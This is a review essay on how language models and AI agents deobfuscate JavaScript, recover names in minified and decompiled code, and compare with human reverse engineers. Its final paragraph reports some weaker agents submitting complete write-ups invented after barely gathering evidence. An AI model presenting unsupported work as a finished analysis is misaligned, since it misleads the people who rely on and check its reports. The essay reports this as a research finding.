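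Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, receives the script with its top-level statements numbered and returns the numbers of the three helper functions. CASCADE checks that these functions depend on one another in the expected way. It then loads them into an isolated JavaScript engine, and a compiler replaces each call that retrieves a string with the string itself. In a simplified example, `console[getString(438)](getString(442))` becomes the equivalent of `console.log('Hello World!')`.

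The researchers tested Gemini on 11,740 obfuscated files, made from about 2,900 ordinary scripts at four levels of obfuscation. It found the right helpers in 99.56% of the cases where it returned an answer. It returned no answer for some files, mostly because they were too long, and including those lowers the figure to 98.8%. The test measured how well Gemini recognises code that one obfuscator generates from templates, not how well it understands the rest of the script. The prompt included those templates and examples of their output.

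The compiler stage recovered an average of 945 strings per file and finished within 60 seconds without crashing on 98.93% of files. That success rate doesn't measure whether the rewritten programs behaved like the originals, although a compiler is less likely than a model to introduce accidental changes.

In an example from Jiang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the output of a program it was asked to deobfuscate. The program prints "world hello". The model worked out the correct text in its reasoning but then answered "hello world", probably because that phrase is so common in programming examples. Assuming that code does the usual thing will often lead to a correct guess about the developer's intent, but here it led to the wrong output.

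CASCADE recovers the names of browser functions but not those of variables. It can recover the function names because the obfuscator turns a call such as `chrome.cookies` into `chrome["cookies"]` and then encrypts the quoted text. An analyst looking for malware may care more that a script reads cookies than what its author called the variable that holds them. Google uses CASCADE to look for malicious JavaScript, after a conventional filter removes most of the millions of scripts it processes each day.

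### When a renaming tool breaks the code

Zhou and colleagues report "100% correctness" for JSIMPLIFIER, but they use "correctness" to mean that the output is valid JavaScript. They found that the restored code behaved like the original in 83 of 100 cases, based on comparisons of program structure and manual review.

They blame the other 17 mainly on the language model's renaming. This would be worrying, since the point of renaming through a syntax tree is to rule out such failures. But their one detailed example suggests a different cause. The obfuscated program has a helper function that looks up a method by its position in a list:

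```js
function _0xgetMethod(idx) {
  return _0xmethods[idx];
}
```

The program calls `_0xgetMethod(0)` to get the first method. JSIMPLIFIER replaces that call with `arrayMethods[idx]`, but no variable called `idx` exists at that point, so the resulting program crashes.

Renaming alone can't turn a function call into a list lookup. More likely, an earlier step replaced the call with the function's contents without replacing `idx` with 0. The leftover `idx` supports this, because the same variable was renamed `methodIndex` in the function itself, so the renaming step must have treated the copy as a separate variable. One example can't explain all 17 failures, but it shows that a pipeline can introduce errors before the model suggests any names.

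### Shorter code and readable code

The simplification score in JsDeObsBench is

S = 1 − L(after) / L(before),

where L counts the operators and the values they act on. GPT-4o's 0.38 means that its versions were 38% shorter than the obfuscated ones by this count. Shorter code is often easier to read, especially when the tool has removed dead code. But deleting something important also raises the score. On the malware, Mistral 7B had the highest simplification score of all, 0.64, while only 3% of its outputs behaved as before.

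Similarity to the original is a better guide, but it penalizes any name that differs from the developer's, even a good one. Chen and colleagues used CodeBLEU, which combines shared wording with similarities in structure and in how values move through the program. When renaming was the only transformation, GPT-4o's similarity fell to 0.55, compared with 0.67 to 0.70 for the other six transformations, although 97% of the renamed programs still passed their tests after GPT-4o rewrote them. The model had probably chosen names that differed from the developer's, some of which may have been just as good.

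Zhou and colleagues asked four models from 2025 to rate readability directly on a scale from 0 to 10: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3. Depending on the judge, the average rating for 60 malicious scripts was 1.0 to 1.8 before deobfuscation and 6.2 to 7.8 after. The researchers summarise this as a 467% improvement, a figure that is large mainly because the starting scores were so low. The prompt also told the judges which version was deobfuscated, which may have biased their ratings in its favour, but that alone is unlikely to explain a rise of four to seven points.

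The ratings are weak evidence of how much of the improvement came from the names, because JSIMPLIFIER had also decoded strings and tidied the layout. Zhou and colleagues gathered 44,421 scripts in all, 23,212 malicious and 21,209 benign. Their main test on the whole set measured how disordered the code looked before and after processing, but it also provides little evidence about the names because they switched off renaming.

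### Names that match the developer's purpose

Suppose a developer wrote a function to deduct tax from someone's pay, and a tool renames the minified version, which computes `b*(1-c)`, to `priceAfterDiscount`. The program still runs and is much easier to read, but the new name misleads readers about the function's purpose. Testing the program's behaviour can't reveal the error, and a judge who sees only the restored code has no reason to object to the name.

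Checking inferred names against the originals can catch wrong ones, but only if someone has the originals. The developers of JSNice and Context2Name had them because they minified open-source code themselves. Zhou and colleagues tested JSIMPLIFIER's renaming by manually inspecting the names that GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, gave to 100 malicious scripts. They counted 12% as hallucinations, meaning names that deviated from "ground truth expectations". It's unclear what that ground truth was, since the scripts came from real attacks and the attackers presumably hadn't supplied the source code. Their only example of an error is `iterationController` for a loop counter called `i`, which is clumsy but not false. The remaining 88% are therefore names that an inspector found reasonable, and some could still misdescribe the code's purpose.

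A sensible name can also fail an exact-match test. Bavishi and colleagues give the example of a minified function that sends a web request. Their tool recovered five of its six names exactly, including `url`, `method` and `async`, but suggested `response` where the developer had written `callback`. The variable holds a function that the code calls when the response arrives, so `callback` is more accurate, but a reader who saw `response` would still roughly understand the code.

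The tool could do this because the minifier had left the function's own name, `http`, and several browser names in place. The code called `open` and `send`, set `onreadystatechange` and read `responseText`, which together clearly indicate a web request. The variable `i` was harder to name, but it was the third argument to `open` and the code used it to decide whether to wait for a response, which together suggest `async`. Someone who didn't know how `open` works would have had much less evidence.

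Surviving strings and browser calls were just as informative in a malicious script that Zhou and colleagues analysed. It belonged to JSFireTruck, a campaign that infected 269,552 web pages in a month with code written almost entirely in six punctuation characters. Decoding it with JSIMPLIFIER showed that the script checked `document.referrer`, the address of the page a visitor came from, for "google", "bing", "yahoo" or "duckduckgo". If it found one, it covered the page with a frame from another website. An analyst can infer that the attacker wanted to hijack visitors arriving from search engines.

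JSIMPLIFIER's version calls the address of that website `maliciousUrl`, a name the attacker almost certainly didn't use. It reflects an outsider's judgement of the code and may be more useful to an analyst than the original name. A restored name can therefore match the code's purpose without matching the developer's name, so the two need separate tests. Such judgements can mislead, because a similar frame could show a legitimate cookie notice, and a reader who sees `maliciousUrl` may stop checking. Misleading names can also come from the obfuscated code itself, like those that Claude Opus 4.6 kept in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*.

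Zhou and colleagues came closest to measuring purpose in a study with nine people: three novices, three with intermediate experience and three experts. The participants analysed malicious scripts that were either raw or processed by JSIMPLIFIER or an older tool, JStillery. The questions included what the code did, what the attacker was after and which web addresses were suspicious.

| Group | Score with JSIMPLIFIER (out of 100) | Compared with raw code | Compared with JStillery |
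|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 53.6 | +12.7% | +5.0% |
| Intermediate | 77.3 | +5.7% | +7.0% |
| Experts | 75.9 | +1.5% | −4.5% |

The gains in accuracy are small compared with the increase in readability ratings, and with three people in each group they could easily be due to chance. The intermediate group did finish in about half the time. If the pattern held in a larger study, it would suggest that experts can already find the important strings and calls in hard-to-read code, and that better names mostly save effort for everyone else.

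### Reading production code

Few people have published careful accounts of using recent models on minified code from real products. In *Minification isn't obfuscation*, Alderson describes giving the coding agent Claude Code two versions of a popular JavaScript package containing many megabytes of minified code. The agent built syntax trees for both, compared them and divided the most interesting differences among ten subagents. In under ten minutes it produced a report on unreleased features, the data the software logged and details of its internal design. Alderson found the result almost as good as an analysis of the original source.

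The approach makes sense, since a syntax tree lets an agent split up a file too long to read at once. But Alderson doesn't name the package or the Claude model, and hasn't published the report, so nobody else can check how much of it was right. He also doesn't say which clues the agent used. Developers often put unreleased features behind switches labeled in plain words, and minifiers normally keep those labels when they are strings or property names. If the agent found the features through such labels, it may have read much of their purpose directly instead of inferring it from the code's structure.

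## Experiments that vary the surrounding context

Context can vary in clarity (whether its names and comments are readable and accurate), relevance (whether it relates to the code being interpreted) and quantity, and most experiments change at least two of these at once. In the discount example, the string "VAT" near `b*(1-c)` made one purpose far more likely than the others because it was readable and belonged to the same calculation. A thousand lines of renamed code from another part of the shop's software might not have helped at all.

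### More code, but no clearer

In November 2026, Queyrut and colleagues published a large test of the quantity and relevance of surrounding context. They took 51 Java projects, renamed the classes, methods and fields with three obfuscators (ProGuard, yGuard and Allatori), and decompiled the results, which gave 175,864 methods, counting each obfuscator's output separately. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B with reasoning turned off, OLMo 3.1 32B (whose training data end in December 2024), and the July 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

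The models had two separate tasks, detection and recovery. In detection, a model received a list of every identifier in a method, including local variables and library names, and marked those it predicted an obfuscator had replaced. The prompt didn't say that the code was obfuscated. In recovery, the model received the correct list of replaced identifiers and proposed a meaningful name for each. Detection can be much easier, since a reader may see that no developer would call a method `g` and still have no idea what its original name was.

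One such `g` gets a URL and passes it to the library function `ResourceUtils.isFileURL`. If the URL points to a file, the method gets the file and returns `file.canRead() && !file.isDirectory()`. If something goes wrong, it logs a message and returns false. Qwen received this method together with its class and the methods directly connected to it. It marked all five replaced identifiers and named three of them exactly as the developer had: `isReadable`, `getFile` and `path`. It used `logger` where the developer had written `log`, and `getResource` where the developer had written `getURL`, a reasonable guess since Java's `getResource` method returns a URL.

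The surviving library names explain much of this success. `canRead` strongly suggests the name `isReadable`, even without the rest of the class. The extra context probably mattered more for `path`, a field that the method only writes to the log.

Such a good result was unusual. The table shows how often each model recovered the developer's exact name.

| Context supplied | Qwen | OLMo | DeepSeek |
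|---|---|---|---|
| Method alone | 5.67% | 4.63% | 9.86% |
| Method and an outline of its class | 7.49% | 6.32% | 13.50% |
| Method and its whole class | 8.35% | 6.47% | 15.77% |
| Whole class, direct callers and callees | 8.42% | 6.46% | 16.42% |
| Method and similar code from the repository | 5.79% | 5.48% | 14.31% |
| Method and one or two look-ups | 5.90% | 5.31% | 12.09% |

DeepSeek gained the most from extra code, while OLMo gained almost nothing from code beyond the outline of the class. The best score, 16.42%, was low but far above the 1.86% average for four older tools. All the added code came from the same obfuscated project, so it showed how the program used a field or method but rarely revealed the developer's original names. The repository search also excluded configuration files because readable names might have survived in them. An analyst with the whole application might therefore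 do better.

Partial credit makes the results look better. DeepSeek's highest BERTScore was 60.4%, but one of the older tools scored 44.6% without recovering any names exactly, so even a score well above zero may reflect little success at recovering names.

The best kind of context depended on the kind of name. DeepSeek recovered more field names (32.93% vs. 24.88%) and class names (13.26% vs. 8.22%) with similar code from across the repository than with the class, callers and callees, but fewer method names (10.43% vs. 13.96%). The two settings used similar amounts of text, so this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of relevance. Similar code may show the same field in use elsewhere, while a method's callers show what it is used for.

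Class names may be hard to recover because they often refer to ideas defined elsewhere in the project. In one program, a class called `SoldierZombie` builds on another called `PazZombie`. A model might infer "zombie" from calls to a game library, but it is unlikely to infer "Paz" from them.

### Why a short look-up helped detection

The pattern was different for detection. When given only the method, DeepSeek had an F1 (combined precision and recall for the marked identifiers) between 80.69% and 85.75%, depending on the obfuscator. Adding the whole class lowered it by 16 to 20 points. Queyrut and colleagues suspect that irrelevant code got in the way. The model may also have treated names such as `a` and `b` as the project's normal style after seeing a whole class full of them.

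Every model got its best detection score in the setting with look-ups, which the paper calls agentic retrieval. In this setting, the model could look up one or two facts about particular identifiers, such as where the program defines them or which methods call them, and received at most 700 tokens in reply. DeepSeek reached 91.56% on yGuard's output. Qwen scored between 80.85% and 87.40%, compared with at most 38.42% in any other setting.

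The look-ups added too little text for quantity to explain such a large gain. A look-up can show that an identifier belongs to the project and not to an outside library, which is directly relevant to detecting obfuscation. But the model also had to pick out the most puzzling identifiers before it answered, and that step alone may have helped it detect the obfuscation. None of the six settings separates the two effects. The model also had to choose both look-ups before seeing either result, so the experiment is weak evidence about a coding agent that can use each result to decide where to look next in a repository.

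The look-ups helped recovery much less, perhaps because 700 tokens can be enough to tell that a name is artificial but often aren't enough to tell what it stood for. A longer prompt alone didn't help. When Queyrut and colleagues ran Qwen through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, with the same limits on evidence, it used five times as many tokens, mostly on general instructions, and recovered 2.6% of names exactly, compared with 3.1% for the simpler set-up on the same sample.

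### Long methods and added obfuscation

A long method gives the model more code, but it also contains more unknown names. When DeepSeek was given the class, callers and callees, its BERTScore for recovering names fell from 61% in methods with eight replaced field names to 49% in those with 32. Only 15 methods had exactly 32, and such methods may differ in other ways, so something other than length could have caused the drop.

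Queyrut and colleagues tested further obfuscation on 100 methods, using only Qwen and OLMo and no surrounding code. Encrypting the strings had little effect. Detection fell by about one point for each model, and BERTScore for recovery changed by less than half a point. Rewriting the control flow reduced detection from 38.4% to 33.9% for Qwen and from 57.9% to 46.1% for OLMo, and lowered BERTScore by about two points for both. Encryption can only remove clues from methods that contain informative strings, so a small average effect doesn't mean that models can do without a string like "VAT" when a method contains one.

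Memorisation could have affected the comparison between models. The researchers chose projects created after Qwen and OLMo were trained, but some may have existed before DeepSeek's training ended. New projects can also reuse old code. If DeepSeek had seen a project during training, a whole class would have made that project easier to recognise, so part of DeepSeek's gain from context could come from memory.

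### One missing name in readable code

A model can fail to recover a name even when the surrounding code is readable. In *Neural Variable Name Repair*, Bagade, Baraya and colleagues (2025) replaced one variable name in each C++ function with a placeholder and left the others readable. Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, restored only 6.1% of the names exactly. It often suggested generic names such as `data` or `value`, even when the surrounding code pointed to something more specific. Three worked examples in the prompt raised the score to 10.4%, and fine-tuning on about 31,000 similar functions raised it to 43.1%.

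Both models had the same context, so the untrained model must have either failed to use clues that the fine-tuned one could use or not learned how developers usually name things. The test had only 200 functions, and some of the missing names were conventional ones such as `i` and `count`. Training and test functions also came from the same collection, and Bagade and colleagues don't report splitting them by project, so the fine-tuned model may have learned some projects' naming habits.

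### Clues next to the code, and clues moved away

In Face/Off's type test, changing a variable's own name hardly affected accuracy because a few nearby operations revealed the type. Shen and colleagues had removed annotations and comments that stated the type but kept these operations, such as the creation of a list. The same operations would not make up for an uninformative name if the task were to infer the variable's purpose, because knowing that `c` is a number doesn't tell a reader that it is a discount rate.

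Shen and colleagues also tested the effect of the names of functions and variables that a snippet uses but does not define. Suppose a function calls `send_invoice`. They would add the line `var3 = send_invoice` at the start and call `var3` from then on. The informative name is still in the prompt but no longer appears where the code uses it. Because the added line might itself confuse a model, they also tested versions that kept the original names and added a similar piece of unused code.

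The table shows how accurately the models judged whether a description matched the code. All local names were placeholders.

| Model | Placeholders only | With unused code | With outside names moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 71.5% | 56.2% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.6% | 88.1% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 85.3% | 86.6% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.7% | 79.3% | 75.5% |

Each model scored two to four points lower with the names moved than with unused code added, and the summaries were also slightly worse. The names were only a few lines away, so the models seem to have had some trouble connecting a placeholder to the name it stood for. But the two kinds of added code differed, which could explain part of this small gap.

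The unused code had a larger effect on GPT-3.5-turbo than the missing clues did. It lowered that model's score by 15 points with placeholders and by 14 points with the original names. With the original names, the other three models lost less than one point. Irrelevant context can lower scores substantially, but the effect depends heavily on the model. All four models date from July 2024 or earlier.

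### Correct comments and irrelevant ones

Correct comments are the clearest context a developer can leave. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, separated the correctness and relevance of comments from their quantity better than the experiments on obfuscated code did. They gave programming problems to four small open-weight models, started each model's answer with comments from a stronger model, such as Claude Opus 4.7, and then had the small model write the program.

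Comments from a successful solution raised the share of problems solved by 17.2 percentage points on average. Random text of the same length lowered it by 17.9 points, and comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8. Because the mismatched comments lowered it more than random text did, the results suggest that the models followed those comments.

Small errors in the comments also mattered. Pan and colleagues introduced an error into one step or the algorithm's name in correct comments, which changed about two lines in ten. Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% of the problems without the comments, 70.8% with the correct ones and 48.2% with the altered ones. Shuffling the lines of correct comments, by contrast, preserved about two thirds of the average benefit.

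These comments helped the models choose a method for a problem whose goal was already given, so the comments did not reveal intent as a comment in minified code would. The set-up may also have exaggerated the harm, because the comments appeared as the beginning of the model's own answer, and a model may rely more on comments presented as its own than on someone else's.

Bug fixing is closer to the question of intended behaviour. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi, 2026) gives the example of `return sorted(list)`, which in Python puts capital letters before lower-case ones. This is a bug only if the developer wanted to ignore case, and you can't tell that from the code.

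In one experiment, two small models from 2023 were fine-tuned on Java methods with bugs. Without comments, CodeT5+ reproduced the developer's fix exactly in 3.3% of cases and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B in 5.6%. With comments in both training and testing, these rates rose to 9.8% and 12.8%. Only about a fifth of the original methods had any comments. GPT-3.5 wrote the comments used in the experiment after seeing the corrected code, so they described the intended behaviour and probably sometimes revealed the fix. The experiment therefore shows that the models could use a reliable statement of intent, but it doesn't show that ordinary comments would help as much.

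Earlier results on the effect of comments disagree. *Inside Out* (2025) reviews studies in which removing comments improved summaries or helped most models understand long code. In another study it reviews, incorrect comments seriously harmed the tests that models wrote, while missing comments did little harm. The results may differ because correct comments help and wrong or irrelevant ones hurt, so the average effect would depend on which kind the code contains.

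### Cleaner code for coding agents

Studies of whole repositories usually vary several aspects of readability at once, including structure, duplication, comments and names. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built six pairs of repositories that behaved the same but differed in how many problems SonarQube, a code-checking tool, found in them. To make a messier version, AI agents merged helper functions into the code that called them, duplicated logic and added dead code. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version.

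The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleanliness made no meaningful difference to success. On the cleaner code, however, the agent used 7% fewer input tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. In one task, the cleaner version divided two very long functions into named helpers, so the agent could search for the right place directly, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. Results for single tasks varied widely, and the cleaner version needed more tokens in 11 of the 27 tasks where the researchers expected cleanliness to matter.

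The experiment also gives some evidence on how the number of comments affects token use. In one pair, the cleaner version had about 8,000 more comment lines and needed 1.2% more input tokens. Trivedi and Schmitt removed redundant comments and restored some missing descriptions so that the two versions matched more closely. The cleaner version then needed 18% fewer tokens, or 13% fewer after an adjustment for file length. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, but the unchanged success rate does not help promote the product.

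Other studies do link readability to success. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, asked models from 2025 to tidy 5,000 Python contest solutions without changing what they did. The models were 15% to 30% less likely to break programs that scored high on CodeHealth, a measure of readability from CodeScene, where Borg and Tornhill work. Comments can't explain the difference, because the researchers had removed them all. But they compared different programs, not two versions of the same one, and code for harder problems may be both less readable and easier to break.

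*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compares agents that build on code written by another agent with agents that build on human code. The agents building on agent-written code tended to solve fewer of the later tasks, with gaps of up to 13.1%. Agent-written and human code can differ in design as well as readability, so the result doesn't show that clearer names or comments would close the gap.

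## Naming and explaining functions in compiled programs

Compiling and stripping a program usually removes more of the developer's language than minification does, and analysts normally read the result through a decompiler, whose output resembles C. Shang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, show what happens to `AES_cbc_encrypt`, a function that encrypts or decrypts data with AES, a widely used cipher. After compilation and stripping, the decompiler returns roughly this:

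```c
if (a6) sub_1B6E10(..., sub_0BA6E0);
else    sub_1B6F50(..., sub_0BAAA0);
```

Despite the placeholder names, a reader can see that the sixth input chooses between two operations on the same data. These might be encryption and decryption, but compression and decompression could look the same. A reader can't identify the cipher from this function alone but could probably do so by following the calls, because many AES implementations contain a well-known table of constants.

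Decompiled code can also lose the original data types. Won, Ma and Jin (2026), in *REBENCH*, give the example of a function that reads three numbers into one record and adds them up. In the decompiled version, three apparently unrelated variables, `local_1c`, `local_18` and `local_14`, replace the record.

Companies usually strip software before releasing it, so people who analyse malware or closed-source products often face this problem. Malware authors may also obfuscate their programs, but stripping alone is more common. Compilers also optimise code for speed and, like Terser, may merge a short function into the code that calls it.

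### Early benchmarks

In the first benchmarks, models were better at describing compiled functions than at naming them. *Reforge* (Koller and Schmidt, 2026) reports that in BinSum, a 2023 test of GPT-4 and similar models, the models gave useful general descriptions but were weak at recovering identifiers.

*How Far Have We Gone in Binary Code Understanding* (Shang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models from 2022 to 2024 on 2,000 functions from open-source projects such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL. A 2025 study extended this to four types of processor. On the most common type, the models' average token F1 for function names, which measures how well the words in them match those in the original names, ranged from 0.10 to 0.27. CodeLlama 34B, from 2023, scored highest.

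The summary scores are harder to trust. Only about 15% of the functions had developer comments, so the researchers had ChatGPT write reference summaries from the source code, and three experts checked them. They then scored each model by how much wording its summary shared with the reference. ChatGPT came first, although it ranked only thirteenth of 16 at naming functions on the same processor. Its summaries may have scored well because ChatGPT also wrote the references.

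Both naming and summarising improved when more text strings and identifiers had survived stripping, though very long functions complicated the pattern. In one example, the researchers gave ChatGPT two functions from a remote-access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. At first it described the functions' operations but not their purpose. When also given the function that called them, which contained a few readable names, it correctly identified their purpose as decompressing data.

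### Newer models, and the same hard functions

In July 2026, Koller and Schmidt published a more careful test of naming. They compiled 15 small C programs at four levels of optimisation, stripped them and decompiled them with Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency. Seven models received each function's code, its call relationships, a summary of its control flow and information about its local variables. Each model then suggested three ranked names for the function. The newest models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, from autumn 2025, and the oldest were GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024.

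The test produced 4,837 scored predictions. Depending on the model, the average token F1 of the first suggestion was about 0.18 to 0.29, and 1.9% to 7.1% of suggestions matched the original name exactly. More than half shared no words with it.

Exact matches are also rare between people. Won and colleagues cite earlier research in which two developers naming the same function chose the same name 6.9% of the time.

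Koller and Schmidt also checked whether token F1 had missed good names. They used a language model to compare meanings, and counted a suggestion as apt if it was closer to the original name than 95% of random pairs of names were to each other. Of the suggestions that shared no word with the original, and so scored zero, 19.3% passed this test. About 5% would pass by chance, so about one in seven was apt. For example, a model suggested "matrix multiplication" for a function named `mat_multiply`. The comparison is rough, since it ranked matching pairs above mismatched ones only 78% of the time, but it suggests that most of the suggestions that scored zero were poor names.

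The models also tended to do poorly on the same functions. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.66 for one group of functions and 0.77 for the other. Koller and Schmidt take this agreement, and the narrow range of scores across very different models, as a sign that the decompiled code often lacks the information needed to name a function. Excluding names generated by Ghidra, half of the function bodies contained at most two meaningful words from identifiers. When the researchers used those words to choose among each model's three suggestions, the results were slightly worse than when they always took the first one.

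A better model can't do much when the code fits several purposes equally well, as with `b*(1-c)`. But models may also agree on what is hard because of the scoring. If the original name uses the abbreviation `mat`, every model loses credit for writing "matrix", however clear the code is. And for 14% to 27% of functions, a model generated a name closer to the original than its first suggestion but ranked it second or third.

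Koller and Schmidt didn't run a control in which the models saw the original source code with only the function's name hidden. If the models had scored 0.3 there too, compilation would not be the main problem.

Koller and Schmidt's programs are also too few and too artificial to settle the question. All the predictions come from about 220 functions, many of which appear at several optimisation levels, and from one compiler, one type of processor and one decompiler. The programs are designed to test the compiler, with features such as recursion and records passed between files. A real media player or banking program might contain more revealing text, or might depend on specialist knowledge that these programs don't need. Koller and Schmidt warn against treating the scores as general estimates or using them to rank the models.

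Their result on optimisation is more likely to hold elsewhere. Optimisation seems to remove functions without making the remaining ones much harder to name. The number of functions they could test fell from 220 at the lowest level to 132 at the highest, and the remaining ones tended to be simpler, so the averages at the two levels cover different sets of functions. When the researchers compared each remaining function with itself across the two levels, the average F1 changed by only −0.006 to +0.033, depending on the model. Shang and colleagues also found almost no difference between optimisation levels.

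### Clues that models miss

Missing information can't explain all the low scores. When Shang and colleagues added two worked examples to the prompt, the F1 score for function names rose by nearly five points out of 100 on average, and ChatGPT's rose from 18 to 27, even though the examples contained no information about the function being named. The examples may have shown the models how developers usually name things or what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

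REBENCH, published in April 2026, gives another reason to think the models may be part of the problem, as well as the code. Won and colleagues fine-tuned seven open-weight models from 2023 to 2025, each with 13 to 15 billion parameters, on decompiled functions and then tested them. The table compares these models' function-name scores with those from the 2025 study by Shang and colleagues.

| Processor type | REBENCH, range of F1 | Shang and colleagues, range of F1 |
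|---|---|---|
| x86 (32-bit Intel) | 0.05–0.38 | 0.10–0.26 |
| x64 (64-bit Intel) | 0.03–0.16 | 0.10–0.27 |
| ARM | 0.03–0.13 | 0.10–0.27 |
| MIPS | 0.02–0.07 | 0.14–0.31 |

The two studies found opposite results for MIPS, a processor design common in routers. Models did worst on MIPS code in REBENCH and best on it in the study by Shang and colleagues, who suggest that its simple instructions make functions easier to follow. Their comparison between processors is fairer because they used the same 2,000 functions on each one. But they also used a different decompiler, IDA Pro, and different models, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

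A developer's intent also seems unlikely to be more than twice as visible in a 32-bit program as in a 64-bit one, so something about the sample, the decompiled text or the training must have contributed to the gap within REBENCH.

The choice of decompiler mattered to these small models. Won and colleagues took 500 functions from firmware, the built-in software of devices, and decompiled them with both Ghidra and IDA Pro. For five of the seven models, the F1 for variable names was between 0.16 and 0.20 on Ghidra's output but at most 0.03 on IDA Pro's. The researchers had fine-tuned the models on Ghidra's style, and the models had apparently learned to use clues in that format but couldn't use them in IDA Pro's.

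Some failures in REBENCH had little to do with understanding, such as when models skipped some of the requested names or reasoned for so long that they ran out of space before answering. The scoring also gives credit for synonyms, sometimes generously. In a worked example, `get_file_name` scores 0.8 against `extract_trim_name` because "get" counts as a match for "extract" and the wrong word "file" carries no penalty of its own. The usual formula would give 0.67, which still seems high for a name that may describe a different task.

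Won and colleagues left out large commercial models, so REBENCH says little about what the best systems could do in 2026.

### Guessing the source code first

An analyst stuck on a decompiled function may search for similar source code. *Source Code Foundation Models are Transferable Binary Analysis Knowledge Bases* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests this approach against having a model write the likely source code.

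ProRec first converts the machine instructions into a form that CodeLlama 34B can use. CodeLlama then writes several possible versions of the original function, with meaningful names. A second model receives five of these along with the decompiled code, assesses their relevance and gives its answer. For comparison, the researchers also gave the second model five real functions that a search tool had found in a collection of about 260,000.

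The table shows F1 scores for function names, out of 100. The three models that produced the final answers date from 2023 and early 2024.

| Model | Decompiled code only | With retrieved source | With generated source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 17.2 | 17.0 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 25.3 | 21.6 | 29.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17.9 | 20.5 | 26.0 |

Retrieval helped only Claude and made Gemini worse. The search tool worked well when the right source function was available, ranking it first among 10,000 candidates 84% of the time. But in the main test it searched the training functions, which probably didn't include the right one in most cases, so it often returned something irrelevant. Generated code could be closer to the target function because it wasn't limited to existing functions.

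Su and colleagues also had people rate 50 of GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries from each method on a five-point scale, separately for purpose and functionality. The average purpose score rose from 4.29 with decompiled code alone to 4.49 with retrieved source and 4.76 with generated source. The average functionality score rose from 4.22 to 4.43 and 4.62.

Whether a model given extra information is inferring intent from the code depends on where that information comes from. If a search finds the exact source of a copied library function, the analyst has identified the function rather than inferred its purpose. The answer may be more reliable than any inference, but it doesn't show that the model could have worked out the purpose from the code.

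Generated source code is closer to inference. ProRec uses what CodeLlama has learned about the code developers usually write to suggest source that could have produced the compiled instructions. In Bayesian terms, this gives a better prior estimate of what is likely, but no new facts about the particular developer. If an unusual program compiles to something that looks like a common one, the generated code will probably have the common program's names, and a reader could mistake those plausible guesses for evidence recovered from the binary.

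### Agents and people with the same tools

Naming tests usually give a model only one function and a little context. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents that could explore whole programs, as people do, and compared them with 48 people who had attempted the same two security challenges in an earlier study. The agents used IDA Pro to read code, inspect data and follow calls, but they couldn't run the program.

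The first challenge, RPC, is a program that communicates through its own protocol. To solve it, an analyst has to decode the protocol, find the administrator's identity and notice that the program generates passwords from the current time. The second, Secrets, is an encrypted file manager with flaws that expose an administrator's file. For each challenge, the researchers graded the written explanation on seven points of understanding. The table gives the average number of points.

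| Analyst | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, all from 2026, did about as well as the best people. They took around 11 minutes per challenge. The ten people with the most points per minute, who weren't necessarily the highest scorers, averaged 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. The models' developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, have all released newer models since.

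The three leading agents worked very differently from people. On RPC, a median of 82% of their moves between functions were jumps to code with no direct call connection, compared with 7% for the top people. People kept returning to functions they had already read, which the agents seldom did. People also relied on tools for renaming functions and adding comments. The most successful agents never used these tools, perhaps because everything they had read was still in their context.

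That strategy may not work on large programs. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real programs and found that the share too long for a model that can take in a million tokens varied by type of program, from 1.9% to 39.1%, and was highest for Windows applications.

In a further test, the agents received the original source code, names included, whenever they asked for decompiled code. The scores of the three leading models rose by only 0.27 points on RPC and 0.07 on Secrets. The Secrets result is more informative, because the models had almost a full point to gain there, whereas on RPC they were already within about a third of a point of the maximum of seven. They read much less of the program when they had the source code, opening 33% of the functions on Secrets instead of 73%. For these models, readable names mostly saved work, as cleaner code did for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the experiment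 by Trivedi and Schmitt.

Testing a model as an agent can understate how well it interprets decompiled code. Gemma 4 31B scored 3.2 on RPC when it had to search for code with tools, but 6.8 when IDA Pro's entire decompiled output was in the prompt. The stripped program evidently contained nearly everything the model needed for the higher score, but as an agent it had failed to find or use that information.

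Some weaker models wrote explanations without looking for evidence. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the agent made at most two useful tool calls and then submitted a complete write-up. A reader without the correct answers might not have noticed that the write-up was invented.

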